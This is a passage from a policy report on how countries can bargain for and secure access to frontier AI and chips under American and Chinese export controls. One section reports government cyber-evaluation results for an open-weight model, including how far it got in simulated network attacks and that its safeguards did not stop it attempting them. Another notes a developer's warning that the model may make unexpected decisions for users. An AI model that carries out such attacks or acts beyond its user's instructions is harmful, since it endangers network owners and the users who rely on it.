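| Supplying an input | India, 2026 | Small gain | Some, over many years |
| Being useful as a tester | Britain, October 2026 | Early access to models restored | The quality of its testing |
| Buying a rival's equipment | Turkey, 2017–2019 | Loss | Almost all |
| Diversion | Malaysia, 2026 | Loss | Some, mostly at its own borders |
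| Political quarrel | India, 2025 | Left out, then admitted | Some |
| Change of government in the producer state | Spain, 2025 | Loss of its written preference over Poland | None |

A government has most control over its laws, its inspections and what it buys for its own networks and armed forces, so these are the sensible places to start. But changes there reliably bring a gain only if the producer state has said what it will give in return. Australia had that promise in an American statute, and India had it in the agreement with Bush. Singapore admitted inspectors without any such agreement, so it had no promise to cite when BIS drew up its list.

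Countries take longer to make themselves useful. Britain had spent three years building its AI Security Institute before American officials reversed their request to keep new models from it. Malaysia and Vietnam want to become hubs for chips and data centres, but a consultant whom Ang interviewed said in 2025 that Southeast Asian countries other than Singapore still lacked infrastructure and had too few skilled workers in one place. A rich state can buy influence faster, as the Gulf deals show.

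A country that keeps all its promises could still face worse terms next year because of politics in the producer state, the factor it controls least. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, by Okun and Viterale, reports that analysts expect Washington to tighten controls further after the November elections, which strengthened Congress's critics of China. Of the four chip bills pending in Congress, one would require exporters to verify where high-end chips are going, and another would let Congress block individual sales.

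Some countries suffer simply because of how American regulations classify them. The November rule restricts factories' handling of certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that Israeli designers cannot obtain authorised status because Israel is outside the eligible country groups. Israel is a founding member of Pax Silica, and nobody has suggested that its designers were the source of the diverted chips.

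A country that cooperates with one producer state also risks punishment from the other. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips could be breaking Chinese law. Okun and Viterale expect companies that deal with both countries to face a dilemma if Beijing takes the same view of the November rule. Malaysia could then regain standing in Washington but lose some of its trade with China.

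### Where the precedents fit AI badly

The precedents are a poor guide to how quickly a country can lose access to a model. Turkey had about two years between agreeing to buy the Russian missiles and losing its place, and in that time it received repeated warnings and a rival offer. In June 2026, Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to cut off foreign users, and those users' governments had no warning they could have acted on. Access to software can also return much faster. Users abroad regained access to Fable after 19 days, while Turkey has waited more than seven years for aircraft it has already paid for.

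Stocks also help a country withstand a cutoff for longer. India can store uranium, and an air force can fly its existing jets for some time without new deliveries, though it will eventually run short of parts. A hospital that uses an AI model through an interface has no reserve to draw on if its access ends.

AI also changes faster than the agreements that might cover it. The State Department took eight months to decide that Australian and British controls were good enough, while the arms on its list stayed much the same. Anthropic released a successor to Mythos 5 within three months. An exemption for a named model would soon be out of date, so an AI version of the AUKUS bargain would have to cover a class of models, including some that nobody had tested when the parties signed.

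Access to AI also depends on the private developer's willingness to share, which is rarely an obstacle in arms exports. When Congress exempted certain defence exports to Australia, American companies had good reason to use the exemption because they wanted the sales. An AI developer may not want to share its most dangerous model, even with a friendly government. After Commerce lifted its controls on Mythos, the European Union still had to wait for Anthropic to provide access.

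Chips fit the older pattern much better, because suppliers have to ship them and inspectors can read their serial numbers. Malaysia and Singapore lost easy access to future deliveries but kept the machines they already had, though the November rule gives the United States a continuing say over their use. A foreign data centre needs BIS's authorisation to start using covered chips to rent Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, even if the chips arrived before the rule. Arms buyers already accept similar conditions. Turkey, for example, needs Russia's approval to give away its S-400s.

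## Why is the importing state usually the weaker party?

If the United States stopped selling frontier AI to Denmark, Danish hospitals, banks and ministries would have to rebuild part of their work around worse systems, while American developers would lose a small share of their sales. Both governments know this before they negotiate, so Denmark has little leverage. Scholars described this kind of imbalance in trade, military alliances, and financial and data networks long before frontier AI existed.

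### Who can do without the trade

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) partly to explain how Nazi Germany had gained influence over the small states of south-eastern Europe by trading with them. Any government can stop trade at its own border, so every trading country has some power over its partners, but the side that would suffer less from a stoppage has more. In the late 1930s Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2 percent of Germany's imports. Germany could have bought its tobacco elsewhere, but Bulgaria had no other customer of that size.

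Hirschman argued that a country's dependence on a trade grew with three things: how much it gained from the trade, how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it, and how much political power was held by the people who lived from it. In AI, the gain is whatever a frontier model does better than the country's best alternative. Adjusting means rewriting software, testing another model and retraining staff. Companies that have built products on American models have good reason to press their own government not to quarrel with Washington.

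A country that pays full price for its AI is as exposed to pressure from its supplier as one that gets a discount. In the 1930s, Germany often paid above the world price for goods from southeastern Europe. Some later readers of Hirschman attributed its influence there to these subsidies, but he denied that they were necessary.

Economists have since modeled the idea formally. In the working paper *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) model trade in which one side can exploit the other's reliance once a dispute breaks out. They trace power to a difference in how much two countries depend on each other's goods.

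Hirschman later questioned part of his book's argument in *Beyond asymmetry*. He pointed out that a small country usually cares much more about the relationship than a large one does, so it may work harder to escape than the large one works to hold it. Britain's recovery of early access to American models in October 2026 fits this well. The request to withhold the models from the AI Security Institute was a national embarrassment in London, but probably a minor matter for most officials in Washington.

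### States that sit at the hubs

Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while the political scientists Farrell and Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), studied whole networks, in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Such networks tend to become more lopsided as they grow. New users join the service that others already use, and the companies running the hubs learn faster because they see more. A government with authority over a hub can then put pressure on countries that have no direct dealings with that government.

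Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a hub. It can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. In both cases, according to Drezner (2020) in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, an actor uses its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

A state can use a hub on its territory to gain power over other countries only if it has laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The United States, working with its allies, could both monitor SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, and cut countries off from it. Farrell and Newman found that the American government could also monitor a great deal of internet activity, but in 2019 it lacked suitable legal means to make its online companies shut out foreigners. The Commerce Department's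 letter of June 2026 provided some, on disputed legal grounds, by applying export law to an online service.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to frontier AI, though they note that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services behind them, not a network in the strict sense. They concentrate on cut-offs. Surveillance is easier to overlook and needs no dramatic order. American law already lets the government compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners, as it did under the PRISM surveillance programme. A foreign ministry that sends its drafts to a model hosted in Virginia may therefore give American officials a chance to read them. It can avoid this risk by running a model on its own machines.

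The theory also has limits. Farrell and Newman doubt that a state could turn a market like oil into a weapon, because it has so many sellers that no single point controls it. Open-weight models have made part of the AI market more like the oil market, although anyone who runs one still needs chips. Coercion also gives others a reason to leave the network, and Farrell and Newman thought America's European allies were most likely to build credible alternatives because they control, or could control, important hubs.

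### What allies fear

An alliance should reduce these disadvantages, but it also creates problems. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) described two competing fears among allies: abandonment, in which an ally fails to honour its commitment, and entrapment, in which an ally drags the country into a conflict over interests it does not share. A government that draws closer to its ally to avoid abandonment makes entrapment more likely.

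The Netherlands faces this choice over chipmaking machines. If it copies every American restriction on China, it may keep Washington's trust, but RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* warns that the country would have to deal with Chinese retaliation. If it refuses, it gives American officials a reason to trust it less.

Snyder argues that a state has more power over its ally when its own commitment is weak and ambiguous, and that the more dependent ally has to promise more. Before the First World War, France depended more on Russia than Russia did on France, so it strengthened that alliance by promising more itself. Britain depended more on France than France did on Britain, so the French obtained a firmer promise from London. In AI, the United Arab Emirates promised investment, security rules and controls on diversion, while the signatories of Pax Silica's founding text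 commit only to "endeavor" to provide access.

The stronger ally still has an interest in the weaker one, however. Snyder noted that the United States did not rely on Western Europe for its own defence but had a strong interest in keeping it out of Soviet hands. Washington has a similar indirect interest now, since it does not want its allies to run their economies on Chinese AI. This may be the best argument an importing government has, but it works only if the government could plausibly turn to China, which Japan could hardly claim convincingly.

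Producers worry about their partners too. In military alliances, the United States has feared entrapment, which means being drawn into a partner's war. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict* reports that this fear has proved largely unfounded so far. Scholars have found no case in which the United States fought for a partner whose aggression its commitment had encouraged. One reason may be that Washington attached conditions to alliances with states it considered risky, much as officials attach conditions to chip sales.

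### An illustration in numbers

The following figures are invented. Suppose that access to a frontier model is worth 100 a year to an importing country. If the producer state cuts it off, the country can use a fallback, such as an open-weight model on its own machines, which is worth 60. Switching costs another 10. The importer's loss in the first year is then

100 − 60 + 10 = 50.

The producer loses 5 in revenue.

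These numbers limit what each side can demand. If the producer tells the importer to replace its Chinese network equipment at a cost of 30, the importer is better off complying than losing 50. But the producer is better off letting the importer leave than granting it a guarantee that would leave the producer worse off by more than 5.

If the fallback's value rises to 90, the importer's loss falls to 100 − 90 + 10 = 20, so it can refuse the demand for 30. A better fallback helps the importer resist pressure, but the producer still loses only 5, so the importer has no more leverage over it than before.

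The importing state needs other importers for that. If ten such importers agree to stop buying when the producer cuts off any of them, the producer's loss from a cutoff rises to 50.

| Case | Loss to the importer cut off | Loss to the producer | Combined loss to the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One importer, fallback worth 60 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| One importer, fallback worth 90 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Ten importers together, fallback worth 60 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
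| Ten importers together, fallback worth 90 | 20 | 50 | 180 |

The last column shows why such pacts are rare. The nine countries that still have access must give it up to help the tenth, and each would do better to let the others make the sacrifice. The producer can also offer one of them a private deal. With a fallback worth 60, each of the nine loses 50 by joining in, which no finance minister would accept. With a fallback worth 90, each loses 20, which is still a lot to give up for another country. Good fallbacks therefore reduce the victim's loss and also make the other countries' threat to join in more believable.

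The calculation leaves out security. If American officials believe that foreign access to a model could do damage worth 30, a loss of 5 from a single importer will not change their minds, but a loss of 50 from a joint response might. The calculation also treats the producer as one actor, although the official who signs the order bears none of the developer's loss.

### What importers could withhold

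Importers also sell things that the producers need. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the chip supply chain has more than 50 points at which a single region holds over 65 percent of the world market, and many of these regions are outside the United States and China. The table gives a rough judgement of what would happen if governments used these positions to coerce other countries.

| Lever | How fast it would bite | Whom else it would hurt | Have importers used it to bargain over AI? |
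|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | Months if servicing stops, years if only new sales do | Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, and ASML | No public sign of it |
| Taiwanese fabrication | Weeks to months | Almost every buyer of advanced chips, and Taiwan | Not as a threat |
| South Korean memory | Weeks to months | Samsung, SK Hynix and their customers | Not as a threat |
| Japanese materials | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea | Not as a threat |
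| Minerals | Months for refined metals, longer for ore | Refiners, carmakers, the mining country | Only as an offer |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Years for new sites, at once for a running one | The host's own income and reputation | Yes, as an offer |
| Foreign revenue | Months | The customers who stop buying | Not by governments acting together |

Lithography looks like the strongest source of leverage for importing states. ASML's most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, each take months to assemble and cost between $200 million and more than $400 million, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*, and ASML does not expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028. But if sales stopped, the machines already in chip factories would keep working. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important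 machine* reports that ASML says it has made 340 of them, 26 of which are out of service. ASML's engineers maintain components in customers' factories, so halting servicing would hurt much sooner than halting sales.

An embargo on ASML's machines would also hurt the wrong companies. Europe bought none of the new machines in the first half of 2026, according to Alliancy's *Champions européens*, because no European factory makes chips advanced enough to need them. The embargo would hit TSMC and Samsung first, then Nvidia, then the American developers, and European companies that import chips would suffer too.

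Washington could respond with restrictions of its own. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points out that ASML develops and builds the light source for these machines in San Diego, at a division that grew out of an American company. American rules also cover foreign products that rely on American technology. He adds that the argument for using ASML as a European weapon depends on Europe being able to act together on export controls. Farrell and Newman found the same weakness in the EU's handling of SWIFT, where the EU had influence over the hub but lacked a strong common authority to use it.

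So far the United States has put pressure on the Netherlands rather than the reverse, pushing it since 2019 to limit ASML's sales to China. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to align their export rules with America's. After that, the United States would impose restrictions itself, including on the servicing of machines already in China. JPMorgan's analysts estimate that this could leave ASML's 2028 revenue about 10 percent below forecasts. In early December the bill had a chance of passing that month as part of the annual defence bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise", and EU trade ministers had already backed the Netherlands for the first time.

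The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington in late June, around the time Commerce was relaxing its order on Anthropic's models. According to The Economist, he was trying to convince Howard Lutnick that the Netherlands strictly enforces its export controls, because Lutnick suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denies this and says it has seen no evidence of it. Sjoerdsma could have raised access to AI in the same talks, but there is no public sign that the Dutch offered or threatened anything over it.

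A halt in Taiwanese production would be felt far sooner, since Nvidia and its competitors have nowhere else to make most of their best chips. But Taiwan relies on American arms, and perhaps on American help if China attacks, so threatening a halt would mean threatening its own protector. South Korea has a similar difficulty and has usually given way. Under American pressure, its companies restricted memory sales to China and upgrades to their plants there, according to Elcano.

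A government can use its control over materials as leverage, but the leverage weakens each time it does so. In July 2019, in a dispute unrelated to AI, Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The companies felt the effects within weeks, and South Korea then spent heavily on domestic suppliers.

China does most of the world's mineral refining, so if Chile or the Democratic Republic of Congo held back ore, Chinese factories would often be the first to run short. China's own export controls show that refined metals can give a country serious leverage, but that is of little use to a country that imports AI and has mines but no refineries.

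Energy and land have secured more access than any of these. The UAE obtained chips by offering a site, power and money, and such offers may become more valuable as Americans increasingly oppose data centres near their homes. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which opposition rose by 12 points in four months. Kenya hopes to attract foreign operators with geothermal power. A host could also threaten to switch off a running site, but only once, because nobody would build there again.

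Bottlenecks have helped the countries that have them more as offers than as threats. Companies own most bottlenecks, and their largest customers are often American or make chips for Americans, so the companies would lobby hard against an embargo. Countries with a bottleneck get invitations and sometimes better terms, but this did not get the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea an exemption in June 2026.

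### Why promises do not settle it

A producer state could try to reassure importers by promising not to cut them off. Europe received a similar assurance about the Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellite navigation network run by the US military, but still built its own system.

For years the American military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. In 1996 President Bill Clinton promised to end the practice within ten years, and he did so in May 2000. But his administration said it could still deny the signal to particular regions if national security required it, and European governments had seen that the decision was entirely America's. In March 2002 they agreed to fund Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, although the Pentagon had lobbied NATO allies against it. Galileo began its first services in December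 2016.

The United States had kept its word and not cut off its European allies from GPS, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make others duplicate the system. Russia revived its GLONASS satellites, China built BeiDou, and Europe built Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A crisis can change what a government wants, an election can change who decides, and an importing state has no court in which to enforce an earlier promise.

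In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature that had degraded the civilian signal. This was more convincing than another promise not to use the feature, because it removed the means of breaking that promise. The nearest equivalent in AI is to let a partner hold a model's weights. Galileo, Europe's own satellite navigation system, also improved Europe's terms long before it worked. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make their signals compatible, and ordinary phones now use both.

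An importing state is in a weaker position with AI than with satellite navigation. Navigation signals change slowly, so Europe could take fourteen years to develop its own system, but an AI model fourteen months old is already well behind. And even a sincere guarantee from Washington might not bind the developer, which also answers to its shareholders and creditors, as Woodward and Rogoyski stress.

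The producer also has less reason to be clear than the importer would like, for the reason Snyder gave. When Commerce restored access in 2026, it kept the right to withdraw it again, which gave every foreign customer an interest in staying on good terms with the US government. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments had concluded they would work with the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in this view because it sells to such governments, but Europe had already drawn much the same conclusion about GPS.

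### Do foreign customers restrain the producer?

Some analysts think the importer's position is stronger than this suggests, because American companies need foreign money. A growing share of American AI developers' revenue comes from abroad, and they are spending far more than they earn. They depend on investors who expect growth, so losing the European or Japanese market could cost them more than the lost sales.

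In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Elcano interprets this as a concession to Nvidia's chief executive rather than to Beijing, because Nvidia needs foreign sales to pay for its next designs. If commercial pressure can win access for America's main rival, it ought to protect access for allies too.

Foreign revenue is a poor explanation for the quick return of access in 2026, although the speed appears to support it. That revenue did not stop the order, and when Lutnick lifted the controls he cited his officials' assessment of the risk and commitments from Anthropic. He might not have admitted to commercial pressure, but if foreign sales had been the main concern, Commerce would probably have restored access to Fable first, since that was the model on general sale abroad. It began with Mythos, and only for selected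 American organisations.

Pressure from American customers better explains the speed. The shutdown covered everyone, so American companies lost a product they were paying for, American security specialists protested publicly, and the customer that sued was American. In the calculation above, the producer state lost far more than 5, because the cut-off also harmed its own citizens.

Mythos, by comparison, had few buyers and little revenue at stake. Foreign users were still waiting after selected Americans regained access, and in September Anthropic offered the next version only to American organisations. Commercial dependence seems to give foreign customers some protection for products that sell in large numbers, such as Fable or Nvidia's chips, but very little for the restricted models that matter most to governments.

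Even the protection for ordinary products may shrink. If developers learn to verify their users' nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. The producer's lost revenue would then be the only deterrent protecting foreign customers.

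## How far can a country protect itself against losing access?

A country that cannot deter a cutoff can still prepare for one. Few states could train a model as good as the best American ones, but many could run a somewhat older model on their own machines for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The older model would keep most hospitals and ministries working through an order like the one of June 2026, though it would not replace a model like Mythos.

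### Training at the frontier

The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski collected. A training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and forecasts for late 2027 range from $1 billion to $3 billion per model. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual working size in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Some of these figures come from a consultancy, and all are uncertain. But even at half the price, one cluster would cost several times what most governments have disclosed for all their AI projects. Outside the top spenders, these totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars, according to CNAS.

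Money alone would not be enough, because new power supplies take years to build and a government cannot hire enough people with the experience of those at the leading developers.

Matching an older model gets cheaper quickly. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same result takes about an eighth as much. SK Telecom's consortium trained its model in about 73 days on no more than 1,536 chips. At the cluster prices above, equivalent to $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, a cluster that size would cost roughly $45 million to $75 million. Most countries that train their own models build much smaller ones. According to CNAS, about two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, less than a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

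### What a country can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a state without a frontier developer can afford.

| Purchase | Rough cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign model |
| An open-weight model adapted to a national language or field | Under $10 million per model | Developers' neglect of small markets |
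| Evaluators and engineers | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Choosing or using models badly |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit systems | Modest, mainly for lawyers and officials | Foreign access to sensitive data |

Domestic data centres are the most expensive form of protection, and they matter most when a developer cuts off an API. Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected chips for running Kimi K3, which would cost $2 million to $3 million at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. A budget of $100 million would therefore buy 30 to 50 such installations, not counting staff and electricity. That might cover a small country's ministries and hospitals, but hardly its whole economy.

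These chips would almost certainly be American. Since November a Malaysian ministry has needed a licence to buy them, so a government has to build its fallback while it is still in good standing with the United States. Chatham House still finds that domestic data centres give middle powers part of the control they want, even when foreign firms build them.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different producer governments, and an open-weight model hosted at home. Buying one model through two cloud companies does not count as having two suppliers. In June, customers lost Anthropic's models on every cloud at once, because the order bound the developer. Buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI protects a customer against a dispute with one company, but both are subject to American government orders. In a June 2026 memorandum, the American president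 similarly told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

A backup also has to work when access is cut off. The hospital in Eindhoven could have its supplier write patients' letters with the backup model for one day every few months, and doctors could compare the results. Without such tests, it might discover during a cutoff that its templates, privacy checks and medical vocabulary work only with the American model.

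A government should download and keep the weights of its chosen open models now, because a producer state or a hosting company can close a download site as easily as an API. Storing the weights is cheap, but running the models is harder, and most organisations that use large open models pay specialised cloud companies to run them. A country that relies on such a company abroad has a second foreign supplier and still has no fallback of its own.

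Small countries can share the cost of computing power. The University of Cape Town is building a computing centre for African researchers with a grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million). The university aims to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 from at least five institutions by the third. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, although European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. Members of a shared system would all want the machines at the same time, so they would need to agree beforehand whose hospitals come first.

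Skilled evaluators cost less, and they tell a government whether its fallback is good enough. Basic security may be an even better use of money. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that for a poor state, a pound spent on patching and password discipline in critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training a model.

### How far behind the fallback is

Kimi K3 offers the best-documented comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests.

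ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. It covers 41 flaws and gives partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at this work, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 earned all its points from partial progress and never achieved a full break-in, which the strongest closed models managed on about half the flaws.

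The other test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most successful closed models finished in six and seven out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure such rates precisely. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

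Both tests measure attack skills, which defenders also need to find weaknesses before attackers do. A country that had only Kimi K3 could use it to probe a badly protected council network, since the model can sometimes break into one unaided. It would be much less useful for showing which browser flaws an attacker could turn into a full break-in. Attackers could use it too, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

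For most foreign customers, the practical gap may be smaller than in these figures, because the closed models ran without the filters that make Fable refuse much of this work for ordinary customers. The gap matters most to organisations that could get into a programme like Glasswing.

The institute also studied open models more broadly that month. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, it found that the gap between open and closed models was shrinking on cyber tasks, and that defenders had "a short window to prepare" before today's frontier abilities might be available without safeguards. The gap was larger outside the narrow cyber tasks. Clark's explanation is that open models can look strong on tests but sometimes generalise less well. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the institute's finding supports his explanation. Developers have released stronger open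 and closed models since July, so the size of the gap in December is uncertain.

### Work an older model can do

Much public work does not need the newest model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting security logs, writing rules to detect intrusions, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code. Drafting letters and summarising documents probably don't need it either. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted version does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

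An old model falls behind much faster on long, multi-step tasks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. A country whose fallback was eighteen months old could still use it for translating and sorting, but its security teams would be practising against much weaker attacks than those they might face.

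### Foreign partners in national programmes

The Sovereign AI Index counted 184 government-backed projects by June 2026. Of these, 59 percent were for infrastructure, 32 percent for models and 9 percent for data. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclosed at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of the projects that did so involved an American company, so about half of all infrastructure and model projects had an American partner.

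The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after April, but that may exaggerate their independence. The index lists only Korean partners for SK Telecom's model, for example, although the consortium trained it on Nvidia chips. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise, so a count of announced projects also overstates how much computing power would be ready in an emergency.

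Governments choose different things to control. Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts India, which has a large pool of talent and 1.4 billion citizens to serve, with the UAE, a small country with a great deal of state money. India has supported models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for use in health and education. The UAE has built its own Falcon models, but its largest campus relies on American chips and companies.

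Britain has one of the stronger programmes. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) within a year. A group of British firms is using the largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, to build an open-weight national model due in late 2026. The government has also set aside £500 million to back domestic companies and plans a £750 million supercomputer for 2030.

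The programme leaves Britain dependent in several ways. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips and draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind, the best-known AI laboratory in London. According to Chatham House, the government's AI plan includes computing power abroad, supplied by foreign partners, as one of its three tiers of computing power. British spending is providing a place to run models and people who can evaluate them, but it cannot secure continued access to American models.

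### China as the other supplier

The strongest fallbacks available for cyber work, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, are both Chinese open-weight models. Chinese models were largely absent from national projects before 2025, but CNAS now finds them in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE have used Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical help with Kazakhstan's national model.

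China also offers infrastructure and membership in an international body. Huawei's cloud business sells models in a growing number of countries, and in July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promised cooperation through WAICO across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* reports that its membership soon grew from 29 countries to 37, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. It is too early to know what the members will get.

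A model that a Chinese company runs is a weak fallback, because many customers who have lost access to other models might need it at the same time. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Other organisations can avoid relying on Moonshot's capacity by hosting the model themselves, since Moonshot published the weights under a licence that allows this, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

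Hosting the weights at home also keeps a ministry's documents out of China, but some security concerns remain. Anyone can train the safeguards out of an open model, and outsiders cannot see what data the developer trained it on. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises customers to set explicit limits. An engineer who gives K3 the passwords to a hospital network should therefore restrict what the model can reach.

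### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict exports of its own models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of some large models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the requirement would apply to any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

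The computation threshold is the same as in the Diffusion rule, and no Chinese model released by late October was thought to have reached it. The largest training run among them used about a fifth as much computation. But Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models already meet the size test, with more than two trillion parameters each, and the next releases from several developers probably will too.

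China's draft export controls are lenient towards open models. They would exempt technology that is already public, so a government that has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep it. Exports involving open-source AI would get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover use through APIs and websites.

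Some of the easier terms favour Chinese infrastructure. Deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese provider that used its own overseas data centre could get an automatic licence. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry as offering the same help for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. A country might therefore wait longer for a closed Chinese model if it used its own data centre than if it let Huawei run one.

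The list was still a draft on 17 November, two days after the consultation closed, but the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) points out that exporters must already register. This requirement covers licensing weights for use abroad. Beijing will therefore know more about who receives Chinese models, and it could later make automatic licences discretionary. An importing country can protect itself against that only by keeping copies of models that are already public.

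American policy could also weaken future Chinese releases. In November The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the US government and American developers were clamping down on distillation and other tactics Chinese companies had long used. Fewer chips and less distillation would probably weaken China's open models, which would also hurt the countries that had planned to rely on them.

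### American pressure on Chinese models

The US government has considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models in the United States. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were discussing procurement rules and security warnings in July, and the Commerce Department had earlier considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. An American association of small technology companies objected in a letter to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member firms. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need open models as capable as those attackers use.

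By November, officials were considering a milder measure. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that, according to three people who spoke to Reuters, officials might require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The rule would cover companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. American officials had not yet restricted any Chinese AI developer's models.

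None of these proposals would directly stop a Greek ministry from running Qwen in Athens. They could affect the ministry if it rented the model from an American cloud company, as is possible with some Chinese models (Z.ai, for example, sells through Amazon's cloud). Washington could then cut off both the ministry's American model and its Chinese one.

### How a fallback affects standing

A good fallback reduces what a producer state can demand for continued access, as the bargaining calculation showed, and a Chinese one may also make Washington more willing to offer better terms. But it can also reduce trust, because officials judge partners partly by whether they limit their ties with China.

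In August 2026 the State Department prepared a letter to tell the 35 signatories of the June AI statement that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives (*U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China*, 2026). *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the letter as turning Pax Silica into a loyalty test.

The United States has not obviously penalised countries for keeping AI ties with China. In November Kazakhstan was still a member of both Pax Silica and WAICO. Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing days after signing the San Francisco Declaration. The UAE got easier American export terms in July although one of its national projects uses Qwen. Singapore lost easy access to chips, but BIS gave diversion as the reason, not Singapore's use of Qwen. These cases cover only a few months, and a penalty may not appear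 until a government next needs a licence.

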